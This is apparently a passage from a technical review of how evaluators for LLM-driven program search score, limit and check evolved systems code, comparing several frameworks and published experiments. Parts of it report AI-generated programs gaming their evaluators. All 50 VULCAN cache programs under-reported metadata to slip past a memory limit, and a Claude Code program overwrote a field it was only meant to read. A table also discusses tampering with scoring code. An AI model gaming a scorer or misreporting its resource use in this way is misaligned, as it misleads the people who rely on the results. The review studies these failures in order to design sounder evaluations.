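A clean held-out set does not correct a flaw in the scoring formula. The table-reordering score, for example, is a weighted sum of the hit rate and 1 ÷ (1 + running time in seconds), with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 at first and 0.95 and 0.05 later. A program can therefore make up for a low hit rate by running quickly, and vice versa.

The table applies both sets of weights to three programs with invented figures. The last column scores them by hit rate alone but rejects any that takes more than 10 seconds.

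| Program | Hit rate | Running time | Score, 0.5 and 0.5 | Score, 0.95 and 0.05 | Hit rate with a 10-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly reorders the table | 0.40 | 0.01 s | **0.695** | 0.430 | 0.40 |
| Reorders it well | 0.70 | 1 s | 0.600 | 0.690 | **0.70** |
| Searches for ten minutes | 0.73 | 600 s | 0.366 | **0.694** | rejected |

With equal weights, the winner is a program that does almost none of the work, because its speed adds more to the score than the 30 points of hit rate it gives up would. With the later weights, the ten-minute program wins, because three extra points of hit rate outweigh the slowdown from one second to 600. With the hard limit, a program that exceeds it loses regardless of hit rate, and speed doesn't offset a poor hit rate.

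Someone has to choose the 10-second limit, and that choice can exclude the best program. Suppose the language model takes 1,000 seconds to read the table with no reuse, and reuse shortens this in proportion to the hit rate. Reordering and reading then take 600 seconds in total with the first program, 301 with the second and 870 with the third. But if the language model takes 100,000 seconds with no reuse, the third program is the best of the three, with a total of 27,600 seconds against 30,001 for the second. The 10-second limit would still reject the third program because it takes ten minutes to reorder the table.

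When both properties have the same unit, as they do here, the evaluator can score their total without weights or a limit. Memory has no obvious conversion to speed, so it is usually better to set a limit on memory. Cheng and colleagues also suggest showing researchers pairs of programs and learning the weights from their choices, but the researchers could weigh only the properties that someone had measured.

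### What happened when searches had hard limits

The spot-instance evaluator treated a policy as invalid if it missed any deadline. In the version with several cloud regions, candidates from rounds 5 to 12 looked promising at first because they cut costs aggressively, but they fell too far behind to finish their jobs on time. Later candidates were more cautious. If the score had been a weighted sum of cost and missed deadlines, a large enough saving could have outweighed the missed deadlines. The rule only catches deadlines missed on the traces used in the test.

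A search often finds programs that use nearly everything a limit allows. In the weight-compression task, Cheng and colleagues scored programs zero if they exceeded 2.5 bits per number, and the best program used 2.49. If a developer sets a loose limit for safety, the winning program will therefore probably end up close to it.

*Agentic Architect* limits the chip area and power a design can use. It estimates both with a hardware model before simulating the design, and rejects any design that exceeds a limit. Otherwise, the search could produce faster designs simply by adding storage. The best evolved cache design used only 0.4% more cache area than Mockingjay, the existing design it beat.

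For branch prediction, the objective was instructions per cycle per watt, a ratio that again lets a gain in one property offset a loss in another. The evolved predictor kept 97.6% of the reference design's speed and used 4.6% less power. This improved the ratio, but a chip maker who couldn't accept any loss of speed would also have needed to set a minimum speed.

Hard limits can make a search less efficient, because a score of zero doesn't show how close a program came to meeting them. Cheng and colleagues recommend giving invalid programs low scores instead of zeros, so that later candidates can build on their good parts. In one transaction-scheduling run, repairing a candidate with a syntax error raised the final score by a factor of 1.1. An evaluator can give these partial scores and still keep the limit strict. If valid scores lie between 0 and 1, subtracting 1 from every invalid program's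 score ranks it below all the valid ones and preserves the order among the invalid ones.

Google Cloud suggests subtracting a penalty, as in score − w × penalty, and tells users to increase w substantially if the search ignores the constraint. This works when the score has a known maximum, but transaction scores have no obvious one. The program that scheduled one transaction in every hundred scored 21,277. Even after a penalty of 10,000, it would have scored more than twice as high as the best program that scheduled them all, which scored 4,386.

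### Testing at several sizes

Meeting a time limit at the benchmark's own input size is weak evidence that a program will handle larger inputs, so the evaluator also has to time it on larger inputs and estimate the growth exponent (1 for O(n), 2 for O(n²)). The inputs must be large enough that fixed overhead doesn't hide the growth. Suppose a program takes 20 milliseconds to start, plus 0.00001 milliseconds times the square of the number of items. Between 100 and 1,000 items, its running time rises only from 20.1 to 30 milliseconds, which gives an estimated exponent of about 0.17. Between 10,000 and 100,000 items, it rises from about 1 second to 100 seconds, and the estimate is close to the true value of 2.

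| Items | Running time | Exponent since the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 22.5 ms | |
| 1,000 | 30 ms | 0.4 |
| 2,000 | 60 ms | 1.0 |
| 4,000 | 180 ms | 1.6 |
| 8,000 | 660 ms | 1.9 |

Comparing only 500 and 1,000 items would make the program appear to scale extremely well. Fitting one straight line to the logarithms of all five times gives an exponent of 1.2, which predicts about 15 seconds for 100,000 items, but the program would take 100 seconds. The two largest sizes give the best estimate, and an exponent that keeps rising is a sign that the largest test is still too small.

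Large inputs don't have to make the search much slower. The evaluator can stop a program when it reaches the time limit, so with a limit of 10 seconds, 100 candidates take at most 17 minutes. It can save more time by running the largest input only for candidates that would otherwise become the new best.

The OpenEvolve settings in the December paper stop any evaluation after 300 seconds. This keeps the search moving, but the limit isn't based on how slow a program an operator can tolerate. A more useful limit is a multiple of the baseline's time and peak memory on the same input and machine, which also accounts for differences in hardware. The operator still has to choose the multiple, and a high one will let through a program that is too slow for a busy cluster.

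No published study appears to have run the same search with and without larger inputs. Adding larger inputs to the evaluator would almost certainly keep very slow programs from getting the highest score, but it's unclear how much of the improvement in quality would remain.

### From simulators to real systems

A simulator can leave out overhead that a new program adds. For example, the transaction simulator ignores the scheduler's own running time. This omission mattered little when researchers were comparing quick schedulers, but it became serious once a search could propose slow ones. Cheng and colleagues note that how closely a simulator must match reality depends partly on the kinds of solution the search may explore.

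One proposal is a cascade, in which candidates pass through tests that are increasingly realistic and take more resources to run. For a network, the cascade might start with a simple formula, followed by a simulator that tracks whole connections, a simulator that tracks every packet, an emulator, and finally the real network.

Testing candidates in stages can save a lot of time. Suppose a simulated run takes a second, an emulated one a minute and a real one an hour. Testing 1,000 candidates on the real system would take about six weeks. Simulating all 1,000, emulating the best 50 and running the best five on the real system would take about six hours.

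However, a cascade can only select from candidates that pass its first stage. If the simulator leaves out scheduling time, all five finalists may be slow and fail the real test, and the developers then have to correct the simulator and search again. Including a few candidates with middling simulator scores in the later tests would help show whether the simulator ranks programs correctly.

A noisy first stage can also discard good programs. GEPA runs each candidate on a few test cases and runs the full set only if the candidate improves on those few. On congestion control, where random start times change the score from run to run, GEPA rejected 89% to 97% of candidates. With GPT-5, it averaged 69, the same as the human program, while OpenEvolve, which ran the full test on every candidate, averaged 92. The frameworks differ in other ways, so the early filter may explain only part of the gap.

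Cheng and colleagues didn't test the cascades they propose, and the OpenEvolve settings for their December comparison turn off cascaded evaluation. The best evidence that later stages are worthwhile comes from GPU kernels. More than half of the kernels that passed their unit tests made the surrounding system slower or less accurate. Realistic tests can be slow even for a small task. The weight-compression search took about 12 hours for 200 rounds because each evaluation had to compress a whole language model.

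### The Berkeley and Google advice compared

The December paper and the Google Cloud page agree on held-out data but differ on much else.

| Problem | Cheng and colleagues | Google Cloud | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow workloads | Use diverse tests that include edge cases | No advice on the choice of workloads | Spot-instance curves that look alike |
| Choosing a winner | Keep a separate validation set | Test winners on held-out data afterwards | Held-out tests elsewhere have exposed many false gains |
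| Several goals | Combine correctness, efficiency and robustness | Lower the weight of a goal that crowds out the others | None from either |
| Broken constraints | Give low scores, not zeros | Raise the penalty and state the rule in the prompt | A few repaired candidates |
| Noisy scores | Use the median of several runs | Fix the random seeds | Reports of noise on two tasks, but no test of either remedy |
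| Too much or too little feedback | Report a moderate amount of detail | No advice | One experiment |
| Tampering | Restrict which code the search may edit | Restrict edits, ban certain functions and hide the scoring code | Individual cases |

The only experiment with published numbers tested how much feedback to give the search. On spot-instance scheduling, a search given only the total cost reduced it by 7.7%, one also given its five worst scenarios reduced it by 13.0%, and one given a detailed breakdown of every trace reduced it by 10.2%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that too much detail leads to overfitting. They may be right, but they don't compare the policies on seen and unseen traces. In the same paper, repeated runs of one framework achieved costs that varied by up to about 5%, so the difference between 13.0% and 10.2% could be chance.

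Google Cloud gives no test results for any item on its list. Some items are easy to run and hard to object to, such as checking that the program hasn't changed any code outside the section it may edit. Others could reject sound programs. One check runs a program twice on the same input and requires identical output. The human-written transaction scheduler samples at random, so it would fail this check unless the evaluator also fixed its seed. Fixed seeds make scores comparable, but they also turn random tests into a fixed set that a program can overfit. To avoid this and keep scores comparable, an evaluator can use one seed for all candidates in a round, change it for the next round, and rescore the earlier programs it keeps.

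Google Cloud also recommends checking how long each evaluation takes, but only to catch programs that finish within microseconds, because these have probably stored the answer. A scheduler that takes an hour would therefore pass the check. Neither list recommends running candidates at several input sizes or setting time and memory limits based on what an operator can tolerate.

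## Do warnings, checks during the search or limits on the code prevent the problem?

Adding workloads and limits to an evaluator helps only with problems its developers foresaw. Researchers have also tried warning the model, checking every candidate for failures, and restricting the code the model may write. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, warning the model still left weaknesses in all five tasks. Automatic checks removed every weakness the researchers' tool could find, but the search then lost all of its gain on model placement and most of its gain on transaction scheduling.

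### A warning and an automatic check

Both tests used AdaEvolve with Claude Opus 4.6. In the first, the researchers used the prompt to warn the model about the four types of weakness (correctness failures, slow running, high memory use and worse answers) and asked it to avoid changes that might cause them. For multi-cloud transfer, for instance, they advised it to prefer strategies "that remain reliable on unseen network topologies".

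In the second, they ran AIChilles inside the search. After the model wrote a candidate, the tool tried 100 times to find a valid workload on which the candidate did worse than the human program. If it found one, the candidate got a penalty of −100, and the model received the failing workload and the type of weakness as feedback.

| | Multi-cloud transfer (lower is better) | Load balancing | Model placement | Table reordering | Transaction scheduling |
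|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human program | $626.2 | 0.126 | 21.89 | 0.692 | 2,725 |
| AdaEvolve | $627.1 | 0.141 | 26.25 | 0.730 | 4,081 |
| AdaEvolve with warning | $627.1 | 0.137 | 24.22 | 0.734 | 3,185 |
| Weaknesses despite the warning | correctness | time | time, quality | correctness | time, memory |
| AdaEvolve with checks | $627.1 | 0.153 | 21.89 | 0.712 | 2,832 |
| Weaknesses despite the checks | none found | none found | none found | none found | none found |

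With the warning, each of the four types of weakness still appeared in at least one task. The researchers don't report which weaknesses the plain search produced in this experiment, so it's unclear how many the warning prevented. In their main study, the load balancer that AdaEvolve produced with the same model had correctness, memory and quality weaknesses. The load balancer from the search with the warning had none of these, but it was too slow on some inputs. The warning may have caused this change, or the second search may have found a different program by chance.

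A warning affects what the model proposes, but AdaEvolve still keeps the candidates with the highest benchmark scores, even if they don't follow it. With the warning, scores fell on three of the five tasks. The gain dropped from just under 20% to 11% on model placement and from just under 50% to 17% on transaction scheduling. Both programs still had two types of weakness.

### The cost of the checks

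With the checks, the gain over the human program fell to zero on model placement and to 3.9% on transaction scheduling. On table reordering, the gain was 2.9% instead of 5.5%.

The researchers can't simply have subtracted the 100-point penalty from the scores in the table, because a weak scheduler that scored 4,081 would have kept 3,981 points and beaten the winner's 2,832. They probably replaced the score with −100 or applied the penalty on a different scale.

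In multi-cloud transfer, AdaEvolve's program was slightly more expensive than the human one in every version, so there was no gain to lose. The program found with the warning and the one found with the checks cost the same, but only the one found with the warning had a correctness weakness. It may therefore be possible to fix that kind of fault without worsening the benchmark score.

On load balancing, the score rose from 0.141 to 0.153 when the researchers added the checks. The checks may have steered the search toward faster programs that don't harm the balance by rejecting shortcuts that do. DeepSeek's original program runs a slow Python loop, so a new program can make the same assignments much faster. It would pass all four checks and score higher for its speed. But the researchers report only one score per method, so the rise could also be chance.

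### How much of the gain was real?

The scheduler kept only 107 of its original 1,356 extra points, or 8%, and the placement program kept none. The original scheduler did shorten the benchmark's batches, but only with a longer search. The checks don't allow that longer search, but it might be acceptable in a database that plans its batches in advance, so it would be too harsh to call the rest of the scheduler's gain false.

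For model placement, there is probably a program that passes the checks and keeps most of the gain. It would run both the human program and the single-scan version of OpenEvolve's program, then return the better placement, or the human program's if the other one failed. This would take about three times as many steps as the human program but never give a worse placement. It would keep all of OpenEvolve's gain on the benchmark, and it would pass the time check if the permitted slowdown, F_t, is well above three. The zero in the table shows only that this search didn't find a safe improvement, not that none exists.

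### Weak points of the experiment

AIChilles both filtered candidates during the search and evaluated the final programs, so a weakness it can't detect would go unnoticed both times. For example, it apparently can't change the number of GPUs in load balancing, so a load balancer that becomes very slow on a larger cluster could pass every check.

Choosing the candidate with the highest score makes this worse. If 60 of 100 candidates have a weakness and the tool catches 95% of them, three weak candidates remain. They are then ranked with the 40 sound ones on benchmark score alone, and a hidden weakness may give one of them the highest score. A separate final test would reduce this problem. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* also used inputs on which a heuristic had failed during the search, but compared the results on 1,500 other samples that the model had never seen.

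The quality check can't have been as strict as its definition, which counts any loss as a weakness. The multi-cloud program costs more than the human one on the whole benchmark, so it must cost more on at least one of its transfers. The researchers still report no quality weakness, so they probably allowed a small margin or compared the program with a different one. Transaction scheduling also needs a margin because the human scheduler samples at random. Two runs on the same batch can give different results, so under the strict definition the scheduler could fail a comparison with itself.

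Even with a margin, the checks reject trades that many operators would accept. If F_t is 10, a new scheduler that takes 20 milliseconds instead of one fails the time check, even if it saves three seconds on a ten-second batch. A single bad workload also brings the full penalty, however rare it is.

*RAISE* (2026) also searches for inputs on which the heuristics do badly, but it is less strict because it scores each candidate by its average result on those inputs. Its researchers chose the average because scoring by the worst single input made selection unstable, with candidates' survival depending on individual outliers. With an average, good results on some inputs can offset a very bad result on another, so an operator would still need a separate limit for failures that they can't accept.

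The experiment covers only one framework and one model, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how much time and compute the checks added to the search. If each attempt took a second, checking 100 candidates would take almost three hours, not counting the language-model calls that choose the workloads.

### Letting the model write only one function

Checks can only catch faults after the model has written them. In *VULCAN* (2025), Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues try to prevent some faults by having the model write less code.

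The first experiment was a plain search for cache eviction rules. A cache keeps copies of data in fast storage, and the eviction rule decides which object to remove when the cache is full. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote complete eviction programs, and a simulator scored them on ten recorded workloads. After 50 rounds, the programs appeared to beat FIFO, a simple rule that removes the oldest object first, by 3% to 5.1%.

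Part of this gain came from a loophole. Each program has to report how many extra bytes (metadata) it stores about each object, because the simulator counts them against the cache's memory limit. In an appendix, the researchers say that all 50 programs reported too few bytes and therefore exceeded the limit. This may have had only a small effect on the score. In one group of workloads from the same dataset, the objects average about 21 KB, so 40 unreported bytes per object would make room for only about 0.2% more objects. The evaluator also passed programs with memory-safety errors, because its tests ran only some of their code.

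The researchers then repeated the search with Claude Code, which could explore the simulator's source code and test its own programs. Ten rounds produced gains of 36.4% to 46.8% over FIFO, and none of the programs under-reported metadata. But the best one overwrote a field it was only supposed to read, and the second-best had an error that could free the same memory twice. The tests missed both faults, and the evaluator never ran the function containing the second one.

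In the redesigned system, called Vulcan, people write the code that stores data, tracks memory and carries out decisions. The model writes only the functions that make the decisions, and each function returns a number. For a cache, the number is an object's score, and fixed code uses the scores to choose what to evict. For congestion control, it is the amount of data that a computer may have in transit. Any number gives a valid decision, though it may be a poor one. The model can no longer misreport metadata because it doesn't write that part.

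Many systems tasks fit this design. With help from a language model, Dwivedula and colleagues identified 234 resource-management tasks in 191 conference papers and judged that 229 of them amount to computing a value or ranking a set of objects.

For transaction scheduling, the design could have the language model write only a function that scores each waiting transaction, while fixed code chooses among them. The language model then couldn't add an A* search that stores thousands of partial schedules. The design would help less with model placement, where OpenEvolve's program sorts models by demand multiplied by size. That formula is a scoring function, so the design would allow it, and the program could still place small, busy models badly.

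The design also doesn't fully control running time, because the fixed code determines how often the scoring function runs but the model writes the function itself. For example, a cache rule that scans the whole list of recently evicted objects slows down as the list grows.

A stricter version of the cache design addresses this. The cache consists of up to five queues, and the model writes only the rules for moving objects between them. Moving an object takes the same time however large the cache is. Dwivedula and colleagues tested this version on two groups of workloads, treating all objects as equal in size. The evolved rules beat all 17 human-designed ones, leading the best of them by 1.0% and 3.2%. These leads are small, but a search can find improvements within a design that keeps each operation fast.

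### Specialising on purpose

Dwivedula and colleagues ran 17 existing cache rules on 106 recorded workloads and found that none was best on even half of them, which they present as evidence for specialised heuristics.

The researchers divided the workloads into ten groups and used Vulcan's scoring functions to search for a rule for each. The evolved rules beat all 13 human-designed ones on three groups, by 1.94%, 21.4% and 69%. These percentages compare how much the rules reduce cache misses relative to FIFO. If the best human rule cut misses by 10%, for example, a 69% lead would mean a cut of about 17%. Each search used only one workload from its group, and the winner was then tested on the whole group, so the results are mostly on unseen data.

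On the other seven groups, the evolved rules came second or third, so an operator would have done better by trying the existing rules and picking the best. Specialising helped more consistently with memory tiering, which decides what data to keep in a computer's fastest memory. The evolved rules improved performance by 2.5% to 7.9% on four applications, and all the searches together cost about $37.

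Because a specialised rule may do badly on other workloads, Dwivedula and colleagues propose a classifier that measures the current traffic and chooses the rule made for the most similar group of workloads. If no group is similar enough, the system starts a new search. Their cache results come from testing each rule on its own group, so they don't show how often the classifier would choose the wrong rule or how much performance a system would lose while waiting for a new rule.

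### Understanding the system before changing the code

Hamadanian, Karimi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Glia* that the problem starts with searching directly over code. A search guided only by scores doesn't reveal why a program works. They say it tends to produce formulas with many weights and thresholds, which are hard for people to interpret and can perform poorly when the workload changes slightly.

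The Glia system uses one AI agent to run experiments, study the logs and propose designs, while a second asks it questions. In one test, Glia designed a router that decides which of four GPUs should handle each request to a language model. It found that 26% of requests had to restart because a GPU ran out of memory partway through an answer. It then proposed keeping some memory free and making new requests wait when too little was left.

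The first version almost eliminated restarts but raised the average response time from 40 seconds to more than 50. Glia then reduced the time to about 30 seconds by adjusting the reserve, and to below 23 by also giving priority to short prompts. The whole process took 20 simulations and less than two hours.

With 100 simulations per method, Glia's routers responded 1.6 times as fast on average as OpenEvolve's and 1.3 times as fast as FunSearch's. In a test on four real GPUs, Glia's router also beat the usual rule of choosing the GPU with the shortest queue, so the gain wasn't limited to the simulator.

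Hamadanian and colleagues provide less evidence for their claim about sensitivity to workload changes. They tried a new workload on different hardware, but the older router they tested there was one a human expert had written for the original setup. It met the response-time limit only up to 1.5 requests per second, while a new router that Glia designed for the changed setup managed 7. They didn't test whether the change hurt the performance of OpenEvolve's or FunSearch's routers more than that of Glia's original one. They also acknowledge that Glia's original router is less effective when memory is plentiful and texts are short.

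This limitation shows the value of a design that people can understand. An engineer who knows that the router holds memory in reserve can predict that it will help little when memory is plentiful. Engineers could not make that kind of prediction from a formula with a dozen unexplained weights.

But studying the system doesn't necessarily lead to simple or fast code. Some of the same researchers built Engram, which works similarly and produced the 456-line placement program that slows down sharply on large clusters.

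### Small changes that a person can review

Zhou and colleagues suggest limiting each round of the search to a small change, such as one condition or one helper function, and testing it on difficult workloads before accepting it. They expect this to slow progress but make changes easier to explain, test and undo. They cite their experiment with AIChilles as initial evidence, but it tested checks on each candidate and not a limit on the size of changes, so it supports only the testing part of the proposal.

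Some faults would be easier to spot if each change to the code were small. In OpenEvolve's placement program, each time the program considers a GPU, one line scans all the others. A reviewer would be more likely to question that line if it were the only change than if it were part of a full rewrite.

The limit could also block good ideas that need several steps. Glia's memory reserve made responses slower at first, and Engram's cheapest data transfer in one run came only after an agent had tried a more expensive version. Dwivedula and colleagues similarly argue that small tweaks to known algorithms leave little room for new ones. A search could avoid this by developing an idea on a separate copy and submitting the finished version for review, but the reviewer would then have a larger change to check.

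Developers would also need to compare each version with the original program as well as with the previous one. A change that slows a program by 5% might look harmless, but 50 such changes in a row would make it take more than 11 times as long to run.
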